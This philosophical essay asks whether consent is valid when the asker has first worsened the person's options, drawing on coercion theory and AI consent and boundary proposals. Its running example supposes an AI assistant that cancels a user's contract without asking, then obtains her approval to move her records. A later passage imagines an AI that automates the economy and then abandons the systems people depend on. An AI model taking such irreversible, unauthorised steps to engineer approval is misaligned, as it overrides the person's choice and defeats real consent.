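# Whether consent is genuine when the one asking has first rearranged the circumstances

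## What consent does, and why the moment of asking is not enough

Consent is a person's agreement that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a competent patient commits assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation. Philosophers call this permissive consent, and Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as releasing people from duties. It is central to medical and sexual ethics, and it also matters in contract law, rules on personal data and, more recently, proposals for constraining AI systems that act on people's behalf.

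Someone who needs another person's consent can often act before asking for it. If those acts mean that refusing would leave the other person badly off, she may agree to something she would have turned down a week before. Whether her agreement counts as consent is disputed, and much of the dispute is about which situation to compare with the one she would face if she refused.

### The conditions of valid consent

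DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, explain the moral change that consent makes as the waiver of a right. A patient has a right that nobody cut into his body, and by consenting he waives it for one surgeon and certain specific acts. Whether his consent is valid is a separate question from whether he chose wisely. A person can validly consent to a lip piercing that she comes to regret, and a deceived patient's consent can fail even when the operation would have been the best thing for him. So the fact that saying yes served someone's interests does not prove that they consented.

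Philosophers largely agree on what valid consent requires. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, list five conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and a token of consent. Competence is the ability to weigh the decision by one's own values and then make it. Disclosure requires the person asking to share what she knows about the proposed act if it bears on the decision and the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. DeGrazia and Millum require little for understanding. The person has to know that he is giving consent, how to signal it, and what the other party will then be free to do. The token is the signal, such as a signature, a nod or a spoken yes. Nir Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, gives the common shorter version, in which valid consent is informed,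 voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide.

Of the five, only the token is plainly visible to an observer or easy to record in a software log. We will call this observable yes an approval, whether or not it amounts to consent.

Voluntariness is the condition of consent most likely to be missing when the others appear to be met. Pugh and Douglas (2016), in *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, distinguish two ways of overriding a person's will. Compulsion makes an alternative impossible, as when staff hold a patient down. Coercion leaves the alternative open but removes its appeal by worsening its consequences. The coerced patient does agree, but the pressure may invalidate the agreement. An old tradition nevertheless treats such agreements as voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas held that acting from fear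 does not make an act involuntary, and Hobbes wrote that "covenants extorted by fear are valid". Both were right that the frightened person makes a choice, but modern writers on consent require more than a choice.

DeGrazia and Millum define consent as voluntary when the person gives the token of consent intentionally and free of another party's illegitimate control. Validity therefore depends partly on the conduct of the person asking. In their example, Diego has a sore neck and agrees to let a friend crack it, and the friend innocently twists it too far. In a second version, an osteopath proposes the same twist, knowing that it is unsafe and perhaps hoping to bring in more business by injuring him. Only his consent to the friend is valid, because the osteopath controlled his decision by withholding what she knew. Examining Diego's state of mind when he agreed would not reveal this difference,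 since he understood the same things and said yes to the same movement in both versions.

Medical ethics also looks past the wording of a request to the asker's earlier conduct. Eyal discusses a doctor who invites her own patient to join a study she runs. She makes no threat, but the patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines. If the fear is well founded, or if the doctor deliberately instilled it, the usual view is that his consent is invalid, even though she asked politely.

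### An example with numbers

An AI assistant manages a woman's personal records and is working towards moving them from a storage service she likes to a new one. Keeping the old service is worth 10 to her and moving is worth 6, so she would refuse if the assistant asked now. The assistant cancels the old contract before asking, and she cannot get the old terms back. Refusing now means finding somewhere else to store the records, which is worth 3 to her. When the assistant truthfully tells her that the contract has ended and asks whether it may move the records, she says yes.

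| | Value to her of refusing | Value to her of moving | Her better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cancellation | 10 | 6 | Refuse |
| After the cancellation | 3 | 6 | Move |

The cancellation is a preparatory action, meaning anything the agent does before a request that changes what the person will choose between. It lowered the refusal outcome, which is what she ends up with after saying no, from 10 to 3. Any refusal outcome below 6 would have produced the same yes, so the assistant only needed to destroy slightly more than 4 units of value, the margin by which she preferred her old service. The more strongly a person objects to a proposal, the more value an agent has to destroy before she will approve it.

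Many preparatory actions are harmless. Suppose the assistant had left the contract alone and spent the week improving the new service until moving was worth 11 to her. She would still say yes, and the assistant would still have changed her choice before asking, but she could have kept the contract, which was worth 10 to her. In *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, a study of when insurers coerce clients into sharing data, Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020) argue that a person loses real freedom when someone takes away options she values, and never when she gains options and keeps all the old ones. By that test, cancelling the contract reduces her freedom because it removes the option she ranked first, and improving the new service does not.

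Whether the assistant's request was a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation with which the outcome of refusing is compared. A request is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. If the baseline is 10, where she stood before the assistant did anything, refusing leaves her 7 worse off, so the request was a threat. If the baseline is 3, where she stood when the assistant asked, refusing leaves her no worse off and accepting gains her 3, so the request was an offer. The facts of the case are the same under both verdicts, and only the baseline differs. The technical literature on AI calls the first the starting-state baseline and the second the stepwise baseline. Many philosophers, in a debate that goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, instead measure from what the person is entitled to.

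Two variations show why neither number is obviously the right one. In the first, the assistant cancels nothing and says that it will end her contract unless she agrees to the move. She faces the same 3 if she refuses and the same 6 if she accepts, and almost everyone would readily call this a threat, because her contract was still running when the assistant spoke. Cancelling first leaves her with the same two numbers and, if anything, in a weaker position, because she can no longer hope that the assistant is bluffing. It would be odd if an agent could turn a threat into an offer by carrying out the harmful part early.

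In the other variation, the old provider goes bankrupt, and the assistant plays no part in it. The woman again faces 3 or 6, and the assistant again proposes the move, but this time it is simply helping. DeGrazia and Millum make the same point with a surgeon who tells a patient that he will die without an operation. Her words resemble a robber's "your money or your life", but she is not responsible for the danger, and she proposes to make him better off than he would be without her. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* uses a similar case to support the view that a lack of acceptable alternatives does not by itself invalidate consent. If it did, nobody could consent to life-saving surgery. This view applies only if the lack does not result from coercion or other behaviour that invalidates consent. The cancelled contract is the kind of case this proviso concerns, but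 the proviso does not specify what other behaviour invalidates consent.

A narrower formula runs into the same difficulty. Eyal reports a proposal by Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly curtails the person's options. This handles the standard cases well. The robber's demand removes the option of keeping both money and life, whereas a drug trial that offers a poor patient his only access to treatment removes no option he had. In the records example, the request removed none of the woman's options either, because the assistant had already curtailed them in a separate act, the cancellation. Read strictly, the formula therefore clears the assistant. To avoid that result, we would have to treat the cancellation and the request as parts of a single proposal, and the formula does not specify how much earlier an act can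 occur and still count as part of the proposal.

Even if the proposal were clearly a threat, we would still have to decide whether it made the consent invalid. Control comes in degrees, as DeGrazia and Millum note, while consent is either valid or invalid, so there has to be a threshold, and they leave its exact place to judgment. A doctor's threat to tell a patient's child some trivial fact about the patient might not control the patient's decision at all. In the records example, the pressure changed the decision from a clear no to a clear yes, which makes it one of the more serious cases wherever the threshold is.

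### Changing the options and changing the mind

Most rules about honest dealing address other ways of turning a no into a yes. DeGrazia and Millum divide methods of influence into those that alter a person's options and those that alter her perception of the choice, which include deception, manipulation and persuasion. Loi and colleagues add that deception works through false beliefs and manipulation through preferences that are not authentically the person's own. But someone who gives in to a threat may be well informed and may act on preferences that are entirely hers. A robbery victim who hands over his wallet does value his life above his money. Loi and colleagues find coercion more puzzling because nothing has gone wrong in the victim's reasoning.

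The woman with the records is in a similar position, and her beliefs have little to do with it. Suppose the assistant had left her contract running but told her that it had ended. She would believe that refusing was worth 3 when it was still worth 10, and she would say yes. The assistant would have deceived her about a fact that decided her answer, which invalidates her consent on DeGrazia and Millum's account. If the assistant really cancels the contract, the same statement is true. A rule that only forbids false statements therefore permits cancelling the contract, although this does more lasting damage than the lie, because a deceived woman who learns the truth may still be able to go back to her old service.

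Fuller disclosure does not fix this. An assistant that concealed its own part in the cancellation might well fail the disclosure condition, since she would reasonably expect to hear about it. But suppose it tells her everything, including that it ended the contract so that she would agree. She may be furious, and she may refuse on principle. If her valuations stay the same, though, agreeing is still worth more to her than refusing, 6 against 3, because knowing why the contract ended does not restore it.

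Persuasion is different. If an assistant showed her accurate evidence of security flaws in the old service, she might revise her valuations and come to prefer moving. DeGrazia and Millum see nothing wrong with this, because honest reasons help a person decide by her own values. Motivational manipulation lies in between. Their example is a doctor who sighs and tells a departing patient how bad she feels about it, so that guilt makes him stay. They hold that such manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it, but that it does not invalidate consent, because its target can still have good options and all the information he needs. That reasoning does not excuse the assistant, because the woman still had her information but had lost her good option.

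### Consent as a constraint on AI systems

Building consent into AI systems as a formal requirement is a recent idea. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, observed that AI researchers had not studied consent, and that systems applied the notion without any means of representing it or reasoning about it. In his example, a software agent posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. The agent should have the friends' consent as well as Alice's, because they too have an interest in where the picture goes. Singh also noted that most writing on consent is about judging past actions, as when a court rules on a violation, whereas an agent has to work out beforehand whether it may act. It would need a consent rule, a constraint that forbids an AI system certain actions unless the affected person has agreed.

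Singh's criteria for valid consent resemble the philosophers' list. The consent must be observable. The person giving it must be free of coercion, mentally fit and attentive, must hold true and complete beliefs, and must meet any legal requirements such as a minimum age. The party receiving it must not mislead or subjugate that person. If the assistant has told the woman everything, its request passes most of these tests, but the criteria give no baseline for deciding whether it coerced or subjugated her. Singh asked whether consent is right if it comes from someone who is desperate, but he did not address the case in which the agent itself caused the desperation.

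A second line of work starts from boundaries. In a series of posts beginning in July 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed treating the boundaries of living systems as more fundamental than their preferences. By a boundary he means an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a digital firewall. David Dalrymple (davidad) used the idea in a plan for safe AI in December 2022. He hoped that a manageable list of prohibitions, prominently including boundary violations, would be enough to make human survival very likely. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects these proposals. Its compiler, Chris Lakin, later suggested in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) that keeping a person's boundary intact might be much of what safety means for her.

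A system that protects people's boundaries has to account for consent, because people sometimes want a boundary crossed. In an exchange with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad gave the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous system would stop the surgeon from cutting. The system therefore needs a protocol by which a person can open her own boundary, but davidad did not yet see how to work out the mathematics of one.

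These proposals are better at catching interference with a body or mind than changes to the circumstances in which a person chooses. A reader of Lakin's 2024 post asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources, without touching their body, would cross their boundary. "Almost surely not," davidad replied, adding that a safety plan would therefore also need positive goals, such as providing clean water and food. Enclosing someone's house in concrete with them inside probably would cross it, because people can normally walk out into the street, and a model of the person that assumes they can would start to make wrong predictions. Cancelling a storage contract seems much closer to destroying food sources than to enclosing a house. An assistant required only to respect boundaries, and to ask before crossing one, could freely cancel the contract before asking for consent.

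The same gap appears on a far larger scale in a comment on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. The commenter imagined an AI that respects everyone's boundaries while it automates the economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This answer depends on the promise giving people a claim to the support, so it doesn't cover people who became dependent without one.

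## Arguments from cases: telling threats from offers

Most modern work on coercion traces back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", and most of it relies on arguments from cases. One philosopher proposes a definition, another describes a case in which it gives a result few people can accept, and someone amends the definition. Nozick's essay made the baseline central to the debate, and philosophers proposed more rival baselines as critics found cases in which his gave the wrong result.

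### Nozick's conditions

Nozick wanted to state exactly when one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some action, A. He started from a list by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and revised it against counterexamples. A university handout, *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), reconstructs the revised list as seven conditions:

1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
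2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially worse choice for Q than it was before.
3. Part of P's reason for settling on that consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has threatened him.
7. Doing A and suffering the consequence would leave Q worse off than not doing A.

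Several of these conditions exclude an odd case. If P threatens Q with "one more step and you're dead", Q may take it as a warning about a loose rock overhead and stand still out of caution. P meant to coerce Q but did not, which is why Q has to know about the threat. Maximilian Kiener, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over his money out of pity. He did not act to avoid being shot, so the robber did not coerce him. The last condition deals with a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word. The speaker may well stop, but talking to someone who could not hear would have done him no harm.

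The condition about P's reasons separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that he will close the factory if the workers elect a union. If he would rather stay open even with a union, and commits himself to closing only because he wants to deter the vote, he is threatening them. If he would rather close than deal with a union, and says so only to inform them, he is warning them. It is disputed which he is doing if he would rather close but makes the announcement to sway the vote.

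All of this concerns a consequence that P says he will bring about. The assistant in the records example announced no such consequence, because it had already cancelled the contract. On a strict reading, its request does not meet Nozick's first condition, whatever the baseline. Nozick briefly considered a similar case, deterrence, in which P makes no threat but arranges matters so that doing A will plainly have bad consequences for Q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also asked whether P coerces Q into not doing A if P's earlier coercion has already made it impossible for Q to do A. He left that question aside, and later writers mostly took up his account of proposals instead.

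### A test in three steps

The first condition contains the word "threatens", so the list depends on a sound account of threats. Threats and offers can take the same form. A robber will hurt a passer-by if and only if she keeps her valuables, and a travel salesman will withhold a holiday if and only if the customer keeps her money. Both attach an unwelcome consequence to one of the listener's choices, and anyone can restate an ordinary offer as a threat to withhold something. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, uses the term "coercee-focused" for accounts like Nozick's, which explain coercion by how a proposal changes the situation of the person who receives it. Such accounts typically need a baseline to measure the change against.

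The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a procedure, adapted from Michael Gorr and Mitchell Berman, that restates a proposal as two conditional statements, one for each answer the recipient could give. If the outcome she likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer.

The robber tells the passer-by that he will harm her if she keeps her valuables but not if she hands them over. She likes the first outcome less, and a person who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. The salesman tells the customer that she will get the holiday if she pays but not otherwise. Going without is the outcome she likes less, but people normally go without holidays they have not paid for, so he has made an offer.

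Because the comparison uses only the less welcome outcome, making agreement more attractive cannot turn a threat into an offer. Suppose an employer says that staff who give up their free Sunday will get a bonus and those who refuse will be dismissed. Philosophers call such combinations "throffers". Under this procedure they are threats, since dismissal is worse than an ordinary week however large the bonus. Similarly, if the assistant raised the value of moving for the woman from 6 to 60, the verdict on its request would still depend on the 3 she gets by refusing.

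### The slave case

The baseline is clear in the cases of the robber and the salesman. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of these adjectives can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and in his best-known case the two differ.

A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will not beat him the next morning if and only if the slave now does A. If the slave refuses, he is beaten as usual. He is then no worse off than under an expected baseline (Kiener calls it statistical), which is what usually happens, so the proposal counts as an offer. But he is much worse off than under a moralized baseline, which is what he is entitled to, because nobody may beat him at all. Judged by that baseline, the proposal is a threat. Few people would deny that a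 slave who does A to escape a beating is coerced, so the expected baseline gives the wrong answer here.

The owner's conduct made the beating predictable. If he had never beaten anyone, the same words would have been a threat under either baseline. After enough unprovoked beatings, those words count as an offer under the expected baseline, so he benefits from his past violence.

Nozick proposed that when the moralized and non-moralized baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, rather than always using the moralized one. The slave prefers the moralized baseline, on which he is not beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree, so he let preferences decide in all cases.

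A problem for Gorr's rule is that a worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and a customer would prefer free electricity. Measured against those preferences, an employer who says he will dismiss a shirker is making a threat, and so is a power company that says it will disconnect a customer who does not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that both are part of ordinary, non-coercive commerce. Gorr's rule would need to limit which preferences count, which is hard to do without bringing back the idea of what people are entitled to.

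### Frankfurt's merchant

Nozick's own rule also runs into difficulty when people customarily get more than they are morally owed. Suppose a shop has sold a loaf for 10 lira all year and now charges 15. A customer who refuses goes home without bread, which leaves her worse off than in the course of events she had come to expect, in which she bought a loaf for 10. The shopkeeper does not morally owe her a loaf at that price, so the expected and moral baselines diverge. Because she prefers the expected baseline, Nozick's rule applies it and classifies the price rise as a threat.

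Harry Frankfurt used a merchant who raises his prices to argue that the expected course of events is the wrong comparison. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, explains that Frankfurt preferred to compare the outcome of the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, the customer could not have bought his bread at any price, so the higher price is an offer. The robber's demand is a threat because the passer-by would have kept her valuables and come to no harm without him. Frankfurt's comparison closely resembles the inaction baseline, or never-acted baseline, in the technical version of this debate in AI, which is the situation that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the start.

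Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on how much of the proposer's conduct we remove. If we remove only what the slave owner says on the day of the proposal, the slave gets his usual beating and the proposal is an offer again. It is a threat only if we also remove the owner's habit of beating him. In the records example, removing the request leaves the woman with 3, and removing the cancellation too leaves her with 10. The phrase "never intervened at all" suggests removing both, which would make the assistant's request a threat without any premise about her rights.

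But subtraction alone is too lenient towards people who control something that others need. A supplier might give an addict drugs only if the addict beats someone up. If the addict refuses, he is no worse off than he would be without the supplier. Nozick had held that this proposal is a threat if the addict normally gets his drugs from the supplier, and an offer if he doesn't. Frankfurt instead held that refusing to confer a benefit can have the character of a threat when the proposer has the recipient "in his power". This requires the recipient to depend on the proposer for the benefit, to need it to prevent a serious loss of welfare, and to face an unfair or improper demand in return.

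Frankfurt illustrated dependence with an armed robber whose victim owns magic boots that can carry him out of reach instantly. The robber says the usual words but has no power over the victim, who can leave. Frankfurt illustrated price with a judge who tells a convicted criminal to pay fifty dollars or spend ten years in prison. The judge threatens prison, but he also makes an offer, because fifty dollars is far less than he could fairly demand. By this reasoning, a baker with many competitors may charge what he likes, but the only baker in a besieged town threatens a starving customer if he demands her house for a loaf. Frankfurt's account starts from a purely factual comparison but ends up depending on a judgement about fair prices.

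### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer argued that whether a proposal is coercive depends on a moral judgement. His book *Coercion* (1987) surveyed American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail, searches and medical procedures, and it became the standard starting point for later work. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. Being worse off than she ought to be usually means that the proposer would violate her rights or fail in an obligation to her.

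The condition about alternatives depends on how the threatened harm compares with what is demanded. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to trample a man's flowers unless he kills a third person. The man is not permitted to give in, though he would be permitted to damage a car to avoid having his arm cut off. A wrongful threat can therefore fail to coerce because the victim should have accepted the harm rather than comply.

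Gauthier's *Just Bargains* retells Wertheimer's case of a lifeguard who spots a swimmer in distress and offers to save her for a large cash payment. If she refuses, she drowns. Compared with having no lifeguard, the proposal is an offer, since it gives her a chance of survival. But a lifeguard has a duty to rescue swimmers, so refusing leaves her worse off than she has a right to be with respect to him. Since she also has no reasonable alternative to paying, he has coerced her.

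Under the expected baseline, whether a lifeguard's demand for cash is a threat or an offer depends on what lifeguards usually do. On a beach where they always rescue people without charge, the demand is a threat because it departs from the routine. If every lifeguard on the coast demanded cash, the same demand would be an offer. Wertheimer would still call it a threat, because a duty still holds when many people fail to perform it.

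Wertheimer's baseline can also fall below the person's existing situation. A district attorney offers to drop a serious charge if the defendant pleads guilty to a lesser one. The defendant was better off before she was charged, and if she refuses, she will be tried on the serious charge. Wertheimer did not regard this as coercion, because a prosecutor with a proper case is entitled to bring it, so a trial leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be.

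Wertheimer did not claim that the moralized baseline was right for every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a third handout from the course, lists three baselines that he recognised: what would predictably happen without the proposer, what morality requires, and how the recipient experiences her position. He also thought that claims about coercion can have different truth conditions. Pressure that invalidates a confession may not excuse a crime. Kiener extends the point to consent. A threat to break someone's window may wrongfully interfere with him without invalidating his consent to a contract or an operation, since he may be able to escape the threat in other ways or claim compensation afterwards.

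### Objections to a moralized baseline

Wertheimer's test can be applied only once we have specified which rights people have. In one case he discussed, a woman's child will die without expensive surgery that the state will not fund, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer held that her consent is valid because the millionaire owes her nothing, so if she refuses, she is no worse off than she has a right to be. He compared her to a patient who will die unless a surgeon amputates his gangrenous leg, and who can surely consent to the amputation.

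Gauthier replies that Wertheimer simply assumed the mother has no right to health care for her child. Using a method from Mark Kelman, he identifies the option each woman would most like and asks what rules it out. The patient would most like to live with both legs, but gangrene prevents it. The mother would most like her child to have the surgery without becoming anyone's mistress, but a decision about public funding prevents it. A society that paid for the surgery would remove the millionaire's opportunity, whereas no health policy would remove the gangrene. In the records example, the woman would most have liked to keep her contract, and the assistant itself ruled that out.

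Relying on rights to judge consent is circular when consent is supposed to settle the disputed right. Some defenders of free markets argue that property arrangements are just because people trade voluntarily under them, and then define voluntary trade as trade that violates no property rights. The slave case is not circular, because we can know that the owner may not beat the slave without first deciding whether the slave validly agreed to do A.

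Critics also object that a moralized account makes justified coercion hard to describe. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting within his rights, and a strictly moralized view then implies that he is not coercing anyone. That seems wrong, since his words affect the gunman in the same way as a robber's affect a victim. Defenders of the moralized view answer by comparing an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Only the first seems coercive, and the moral difference explains why. The objection matters less for consent than for political philosophy, because we could say that the police officer coerces the gunman and still deny that legitimate pressure of this kind always invalidates an agreement. Kiener notes that defenders of non-moralized views often admit that they cannot directly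 explain when coercion invalidates consent, and may need a value judgement to do so.

Blackmail presents a harder problem for the moralized baseline. Suppose a researcher knows about someone's crimes and threatens to report him to the police unless he enrols in a clinical trial. She is free to report him, and he has no right to her silence, so refusing leaves him no worse off than he is entitled to be. Yet his consent to the trial looks worthless. Some moralized theories therefore include a rule against linking a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. Comparing outcomes is then no longer enough to identify every illegitimate proposal.

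Giving up moral premises creates problems too. In 1923 Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, argued that private property is itself a system of coercion. The state will enforce a factory owner's right to shut people out, so he can set terms for anyone who needs work there. Hale meant this as a description, without blame, and he thought that workers also coerce owners when they withhold their labour. Matt Zwolinski's article *Are markets coercive?* (2026), in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, charges this account with "baseline nihilism". Every arrangement of rights leaves some people with fewer options than they would have had under another. If that counts as coercion, then moving rights from one group to another only changes who coerces whom, and no society contains more coercion than any other. Zwolinski points out in a blog post, *Are Markets Coercive?*, that by Hale's reasoning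 a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

Zwolinski would still identify coercion by factual rather than moral criteria, as one party's use of institutionally backed power to restrict another's options. He would then grade its importance by what the person loses, what alternatives remain and how direct the compulsion is. This may suit a judgement about labour markets, but we cannot tell from a grade alone where consent stops being valid. His criticism of Hale still applies to consent rules. Whatever the assistant does, we can conceive of a situation in which the woman would have been better off, so a rule needs a specified situation for comparison and a reason for choosing it.

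### The baselines applied to the records example

If the woman refuses, her outcome is worth 3. The assistant's request could be a threat or an offer under either the expected or the moralized baseline, depending on facts the example leaves open.

| Baseline | Value of the baseline to her | Refusing compared with the baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, judged before the cancellation | 10 | 7 worse | Threat |
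| Expected, judged when the assistant asks | 3 | The same | Offer |
| Moralized, if the assistant had no authority to cancel | 10 | 7 worse | Threat |
| Moralized, if she had given it a free hand with her contracts | 3 | The same | Offer |
| Moralized, if it could cancel but owed her a replacement worth 5 | 5 | 2 worse | Threat |

The expected baseline depends on the date chosen, because she could expect to keep her service only before the cancellation. Choosing that earlier date does not fully solve the problem. Expectations also depend on past conduct, so the assistant, like the slave owner, would benefit from having done the same thing before. If it had already cancelled her email and calendar services in this way, she might have expected this cancellation too, and the expected baseline would have been close to 3 even a week earlier.

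The moralized baseline doesn't fall in this way. Someone who steals a bicycle does not reduce what its owner is entitled to, however many bicycles he has stolen. But the verdict depends on whether the assistant had the authority to cancel, which depends on what the woman agreed to when she put it in charge of her records. So to judge her consent to the move, we first have to judge whether she had consented to the cancellation.

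Even if the request is a threat, it may not meet Wertheimer's other condition, that the woman has no reasonable alternative. She can refuse and find storage worth 3 to her, which is a nuisance but still a reasonable alternative, so her consent would be valid on his test. The condition would be met if she needed the records for medical treatment the next morning and no other service could have them ready. An agent could exploit this condition by leaving her with a refusal worth 5, just under the value of moving. She would still agree, and few people would say that she had no choice. The condition stops trivial threats from invalidating consent, but it also permits pressure just large enough to change her answer.

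Cases are useful for eliminating baselines. The slave case rules out relying on prediction alone, and the shirking worker case rules out relying on unrestricted preference. Both work because nearly everyone agrees about the verdict. The records example lacks that agreement, because people who disagree about an assistant's authority will disagree about its request. The standard cases also combine several features. The robber makes a threat, violates a right and leaves his victim no tolerable way out, so our reaction to him cannot show which of these invalidates an agreement. The lifeguard case separates duty from expectation, but the lifeguard did not put the swimmer in the water. To learn whether it matters that the asker created the need, we have to vary only that fact, as in David Zimmerman's example of an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing her from leaving.

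## Arguments from cases: offers from someone who created the need

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) asked whether an employer coerces a worker whose only alternative to a miserable job is hunger. Nozick had held in 1974 that such a worker chooses voluntarily as long as everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman wanted an answer that did not depend on rights. Critics call capitalism coercive to show that something is wrong with it, and that argument fails if we have to settle what is wrong before we can identify the coercion. He thought coercion is wrong because it makes people less free, so an account of coercion should explain how one person reduces another's freedom.

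He conceded that the slave owner in Nozick's example makes a genuine offer. But the slave would much prefer not to be a slave at all, and the owner keeps him from that. Zimmerman generalised this into two conditions. An offer coerces the person who receives it if:

1. some alternative to the situation he was in before the offer is feasible, and he would strongly prefer it; and
2. the person making the offer actively prevents him from having that alternative.

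The feasibility condition excludes alternatives that are historically, economically or technologically impossible, however much the person receiving the offer would like them. Zimmerman includes the prevention condition because he thinks coercion depends on how that person became so vulnerable, and not only on how bad the offer is and whether the person is in a position to refuse it.

### The island

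Zimmerman's main example varies only whether the person making the offer created the need. A kidnaps a man from the mainland, takes him to the island where A owns a factory, and abandons him on the beach. Every job in the factory is considerably worse than those the man could get at home. A plans to offer him one the next day, with starvation as the alternative. B, who owns the only other factory on the island and had no part in the kidnapping, gets to the beach first and makes the same kind of offer for a job just as bad.

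Both owners exploit the man's misfortune, but Zimmerman holds that only A coerces him. If the wage is unfairly low, both owners wrong him by offering it, but A has already wronged him by putting him where others can exploit him.

One might reply that the man's position is the same whoever put him there, and Zimmerman accepted this. If a storm had washed him ashore, he would have been just as unfree to look for work on the mainland. But coercion is something one person does to another, and a castaway's employer did nothing to strand him.

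In the records example, the old provider's bankruptcy corresponds to the storm, and the assistant's cancellation of the contract corresponds to the kidnapping. Zimmerman's account is consistent with the results of both baselines. The request is an offer when measured from the moment of asking, and it is coercive because the assistant has prevented the woman from having the contract worth 10.

Zimmerman also required a minimum amount of pressure. Complying must be considerably better for the victim than refusing, which we can write as

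u(comply) − u(refuse) ≥ n,

where u is the value of each outcome to the victim and n is a threshold that he did not try to fix. "Your money or your life" clearly passes. A demand for $199 from a man who will otherwise get ink on his $200 white blazer passes only if n is extremely low. In the records example the difference is 6 − 3 = 3. With a refusal worth 5 it would be only 1, although the woman would still have lost half the value of her contract. The formula measures the pressure on her when she chooses, which can be slight even when she has already lost a great deal.

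### What counts as preventing

Someone who did not bring the man to the island can still keep him there. In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, his 1983 reply to a critic, Zimmerman imagines that the man, instead of accepting B's offer, starts building a boat from material he finds on the beach. B's henchmen smash it. In another version, B foresees the escape and quickly acquires all the unclaimed boat-building material on the island. Both versions meet the prevention condition, because B keeps the man from leaving on his own. The second is easy to mistake for ordinary business, since B touches nothing that belongs to the man and acts before the man tries to leave.

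An example from the 1981 article is even closer to a preparatory action. P knows that Q is going boating and cannot swim, and he removes the life-jacket from its compartment. The boat capsizes, and P, who could easily rescue Q, offers to do so in return for Q's life savings. Zimmerman counts this as coercive although P did not throw Q into the water. Q would not have noticed any harm from the missing life-jacket until the boat capsized. An assistant could do something similar by deleting the spare copy of someone's records months before the storage provider fails. A consent rule limited to immediate losses would not cover this.

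Buying up a necessity can also count as preventing someone from getting it. If P quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an infected man an outrageous price, Zimmerman is inclined to say that P coerces him. If instead an accident destroys all the other penicillin in the world, and P charges the same man the same price, P only exploits him.

It is less clear whether the person making the offer must have intended to create the vulnerability. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors. One charges a suspect with heroin trafficking because he believes he can prove it, and only later thinks of accepting a plea to possession in return for evidence against accomplices. The other knows his case is weak and brings the trafficking charge to scare the suspect into a plea. Both put the suspect in the position that makes the bargain attractive, but Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's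 offer is coercive. He could not say whether such an intention is always necessary or, if it isn't, why some cases require it.

Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, turns this uncertainty into an objection. The kidnapper means to create a hard choice, whereas employers who pursue better business conditions may worsen their workers' alternatives only as a side effect. If side effects count as prevention, ordinary competition becomes coercive, but if only deliberate acts count, Tretyakov argues, the requirement of intention makes the prevention condition redundant. That last step seems too quick, because a person can intend to corner someone but fail to remove any of his options, leaving nothing for an offer to exploit. Still, the objection shows that the condition needs a definite rule about side effects. If the assistant had cancelled the contract to save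 a fee and thought of the new service only the next day, the woman would face the same values of 3 and 6, yet the case of the two prosecutors suggests that Zimmerman might judge the request differently.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander argued in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983) that these conditions make every offer coercive. Anyone who receives an offer would strongly prefer to own all of society's wealth, and whoever makes the offer helps to prevent that. Even an offer of $10,000 a week to teach classes would be coercive, because Alexander would rather write cheques on the employer's bank account and the employer stops him. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercive Wage Offers* gives a more modest version, in which capitalists could hand all their capital to their workers. The workers would presumably prefer this, so every wage offer from a capitalist who keeps his capital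 would be coercive. An account with this result could not distinguish one employer from another, which is close to Zwolinski's complaint about Hale.

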